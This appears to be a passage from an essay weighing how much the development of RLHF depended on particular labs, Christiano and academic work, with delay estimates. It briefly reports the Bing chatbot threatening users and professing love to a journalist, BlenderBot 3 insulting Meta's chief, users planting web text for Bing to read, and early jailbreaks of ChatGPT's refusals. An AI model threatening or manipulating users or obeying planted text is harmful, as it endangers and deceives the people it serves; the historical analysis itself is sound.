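Habryka made this point about Anthropic, saying that its early RLHF staff were largely the people who had done that work at OpenAI. He said he would be more impressed by a team with no connection to Christiano's organisation or opinions.

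DeepMind is a more complicated case because it already knew how to use human feedback before Irving arrived. In 2019 Leike, Martic and Ngo were training characters in simulated worlds to follow written instructions, partly with RLHF, according to *What just happened?*. But DeepMind lacked enthusiasm for large language models. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, thought language had limited value to a system with no experience of the physical world. Irving argued that people had such experience and had already put much of it into words. He also knew, but could not tell his new colleagues, that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2.

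Hassabis did not expect Sparrow's training to work, even after DeepMind had its own large model, because "just using RL seemed too easy". Ngo takes this remark from Sebastian Mallaby's book. Hassabis made it after Sparrow had succeeded, but as with Christiano's memory of the doubters, hindsight bias probably did not produce it. If Hassabis remembers correctly, RLHF for chatbots did not look inevitable to the head of one of the best-funded laboratories in the world.

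Shared staff make the three examples much weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three companies has a 50% chance of developing a method by a certain date. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%. If all three depend on the same small group of people, they succeed or fail together, and that probability is only 50%. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are much closer to the second case.

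The academic groups that introduced learning from comparisons in 2011 and 2012 worked in different places on different problems and had no common employer. Removing any one of them would probably have made little difference to Christiano's team, which could have learned the same lesson from the others.

### Chatbots built by other routes

Around the time OpenAI adopted RLHF, some companies built chatbots that did not use it, or may not have. These chatbots give a rough idea of what users might have had without RLHF.

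| Chatbot | Training | Behaviour | Other differences from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, Google, January 2022 | Human ratings used to filter and rank the model's answers, with no reinforcement learning | Mostly sensible in Google's tests, but with invented facts | Google gave the public only limited access |
| BlenderBot 3, Meta, August 2022 | Conversations and other examples, plus safety filters | Insulted Meta's chief executive and repeated conspiracy theories | A weaker underlying model, with web search and long-term memory |
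| Bing chatbot, Microsoft, February 2023 | Unconfirmed | Threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist | A more capable model, GPT-4, connected to a search engine |

LaMDA is the most informative of these. Google's raters marked whether answers were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and LaMDA learned to predict their marks. For each message, it generated several possible replies, discarded any that seemed unsafe, and returned the one with the best predicted marks. Raters judged about 92% of its replies sensible, compared with about 80% before this training. Google posted the LaMDA paper a week before OpenAI announced InstructGPT.

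Ranking can improve replies a lot without reinforcement learning. If a model gives an excellent reply 10% of the time and a perfect ranker picks the best of 16 replies, the user sees an excellent one with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. But the company pays for 16 replies and uses one. RLHF trains the model to write the better reply on the first try, so a company with millions of users would have had a reason to move from ranking to something like RLHF.

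LaMDA also shows that interest in conversational AI did not depend on the alignment community. Two of its leading developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public two months before ChatGPT. The company has not published enough about that early model for outsiders to know how it was trained.

Treating BlenderBot 3 as a warning of what happens without RLHF is unfair to Meta. Its underlying language model was weaker than the ones OpenAI was using by then, so some of its blunders may have had nothing to do with the final training. Journalists also reported its worst replies. Meta said that users of the public demonstration had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate. Most users probably don't flag messages that annoy them, so the true rate may have been higher, but the famous examples were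 not typical.

The Bing chatbot would be the best comparison, since its underlying model was at least as capable as ChatGPT's. Habryka cited it as evidence that the next best method after RLHF produced something a company could hardly sell. Ngo makes a similar argument in *What just happened?*, where he states as fact that Bing's model had no RLHF. That claim seems to come from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, who inferred it from the chatbot's behaviour. Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed it.

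Even if Branwen guessed correctly, poor training of another kind could explain much of what went wrong. One participant in the discussion with Christiano noticed that Bing repeated itself heavily, a fault he had not seen in LaMDA or in an OpenAI model trained only on good examples. He concluded that Microsoft had done a bad job of supervised training. Branwen pointed out that Bing could read web pages, and that users were planting text online for it to find. ChatGPT had no web access at the time, so nobody could attack it that way.

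These examples suggest that companies would probably have released chatbots without RLHF, and that the first ones would probably have been less reliable. The examples can't show how long companies would have tolerated the unreliability before finding a remedy.

### Removing the academic work instead

The same test applies to academia, and the result again depends on how much one removes. One could remove only the research on learning from people's approval and preferences, including TAMER, the work on comparisons, and the systems that learned from ratings of text. Christiano would still have had a starting point, because he was already writing about training AI on human evaluations in 2015. His team would have had to discover for itself the advantages of comparisons and how to choose which ones to request, but a group of that ability seems capable of both. Akrour's group had the basic approach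 first, but that does not show that Christiano's team could not have found it alone.

The researchers would have taken longer to replace the drift penalty, though not necessarily much longer. They would have seen from the model's odd answers that it needed some restraint. They might have stopped training early or mixed in ordinary text before arriving at Jaques's solution.

Without robustness research, RLHF would have changed less than the safeguards around it. Alignment researchers would have had to develop their own methods for attacking models and standards for testing defences. Users would have helped a lot, since people began publishing ways around ChatGPT's refusals within days of its release. Companies would probably have learned from those users, after launch instead of before, that defences tend to fail against determined attackers.

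The tools are much harder to replace. The 2017 experiments ran Atari games on software from the University of Alberta and used a physics simulator that Emanuel Todorov developed at the University of Washington. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm that Schulman published as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Without academia, alignment researchers would have had to build the Atari software, the simulator and the algorithm themselves, and someone else would have had to train Schulman and Christiano.

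Open publication, some of it by companies, mattered too. Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017. A year later, Alec Radford used it for the first GPT, which he developed for reasons unrelated to alignment. Christiano had tried RLHF on an older kind of language model, but the attempt had not looked worth scaling up. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, his team might have had RLHF working on Atari and robots but no language model good enough to use it on.

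It would be unfair to compare losing all of academic machine learning with losing the alignment community. Academic machine learning represents tens of thousands of people and decades of work, compared with perhaps a few hundred people and a decade or so for alignment. Nearly every modern technology would suffer more from the loss of academic machine learning. A fairer comparison would include only the alignment researchers and the academics who worked on human feedback, and the difference between those groups is much smaller.

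### Why the path taken looks like the only one

Because RLHF succeeded, hindsight makes it seem obvious that somebody would have developed it. Hindsight also makes each step in its actual development seem essential. One person can hold both beliefs, though they conflict, and conclude that the method was inevitable but that their own contribution to it was indispensable.

The alternatives to RLHF look worse than they were because most people stopped working on them. After ChatGPT, companies spent heavily on improving RLHF, while LaMDA's style of ranking received far less attention as a complete method. Comparing today's RLHF with the ranking of January 2022 therefore sets years of development against almost none. With more work, ranking might have run into a serious obstacle, or it might have become efficient enough to make reinforcement learning unnecessary. Christiano has mentioned another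 route, in which a sufficiently good language model predicts what people would prefer and developers collect hardly any new ratings.

Some alternative safeguards were never invented (in Price's terms, they are apples that nobody picked), so a historian can't compare RLHF with them.

### How long the delay might have been

Any estimate of the delay is a guess, so this section states its assumptions. The ranges below estimate how much later RLHF would have been used on a general-purpose language model available to customers, which OpenAI first did in January 2022. Each case removes a community's work from 2015 onward, and the academic cases also remove earlier work. OpenAI and DeepMind exist in every case except possibly the last.

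| What is removed | Assumptions for the short delay | Assumptions for the long delay | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano alone | Irving, Leike and Schulman do the same work on the same schedule | They start two years later and make up half the lost time because models have improved | 0–1 year |
| The alignment community | Large models arrive on time, and a company moves from ranking to reinforcement learning within a year | Large models arrive two years late, and companies then spend two years on examples and filters first | 1–4 years |
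| Academic work on learning from people | Alignment researchers reinvent what they need as they go | They lose six months each on comparisons, on reward models for text and on the drift penalty | 0–1½ years |
| All academic machine learning | None that seem reasonable | None that seem reasonable | No useful estimate |

The figures are estimates, and the range changes with the assumptions behind them. The estimate for the alignment community depends most on who would have scaled up language models without Amodei. Google was already building larger ones for its own purposes, which supports the shorter delay, although the reluctance at DeepMind before Irving arrived supports the longer one.

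The answer also depends on what counts as RLHF. If the important part is a learned model of human ratings, and reinforcement learning is only one way to use it, then LaMDA already had the safeguard in January 2022 and the shortest delay falls from one year to zero. If companies had found ranking responses good enough, they might never have adopted RLHF, and the safeguard would have been different rather than delayed.

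Internal company documents could narrow these ranges. If Google's plans from 2020 or 2021 included reinforcement learning on LaMDA's ratings, that would suggest a short delay, especially if the engineers who proposed it did not get the idea from OpenAI. Plans that relied only on better filters and more example conversations would suggest a longer delay.
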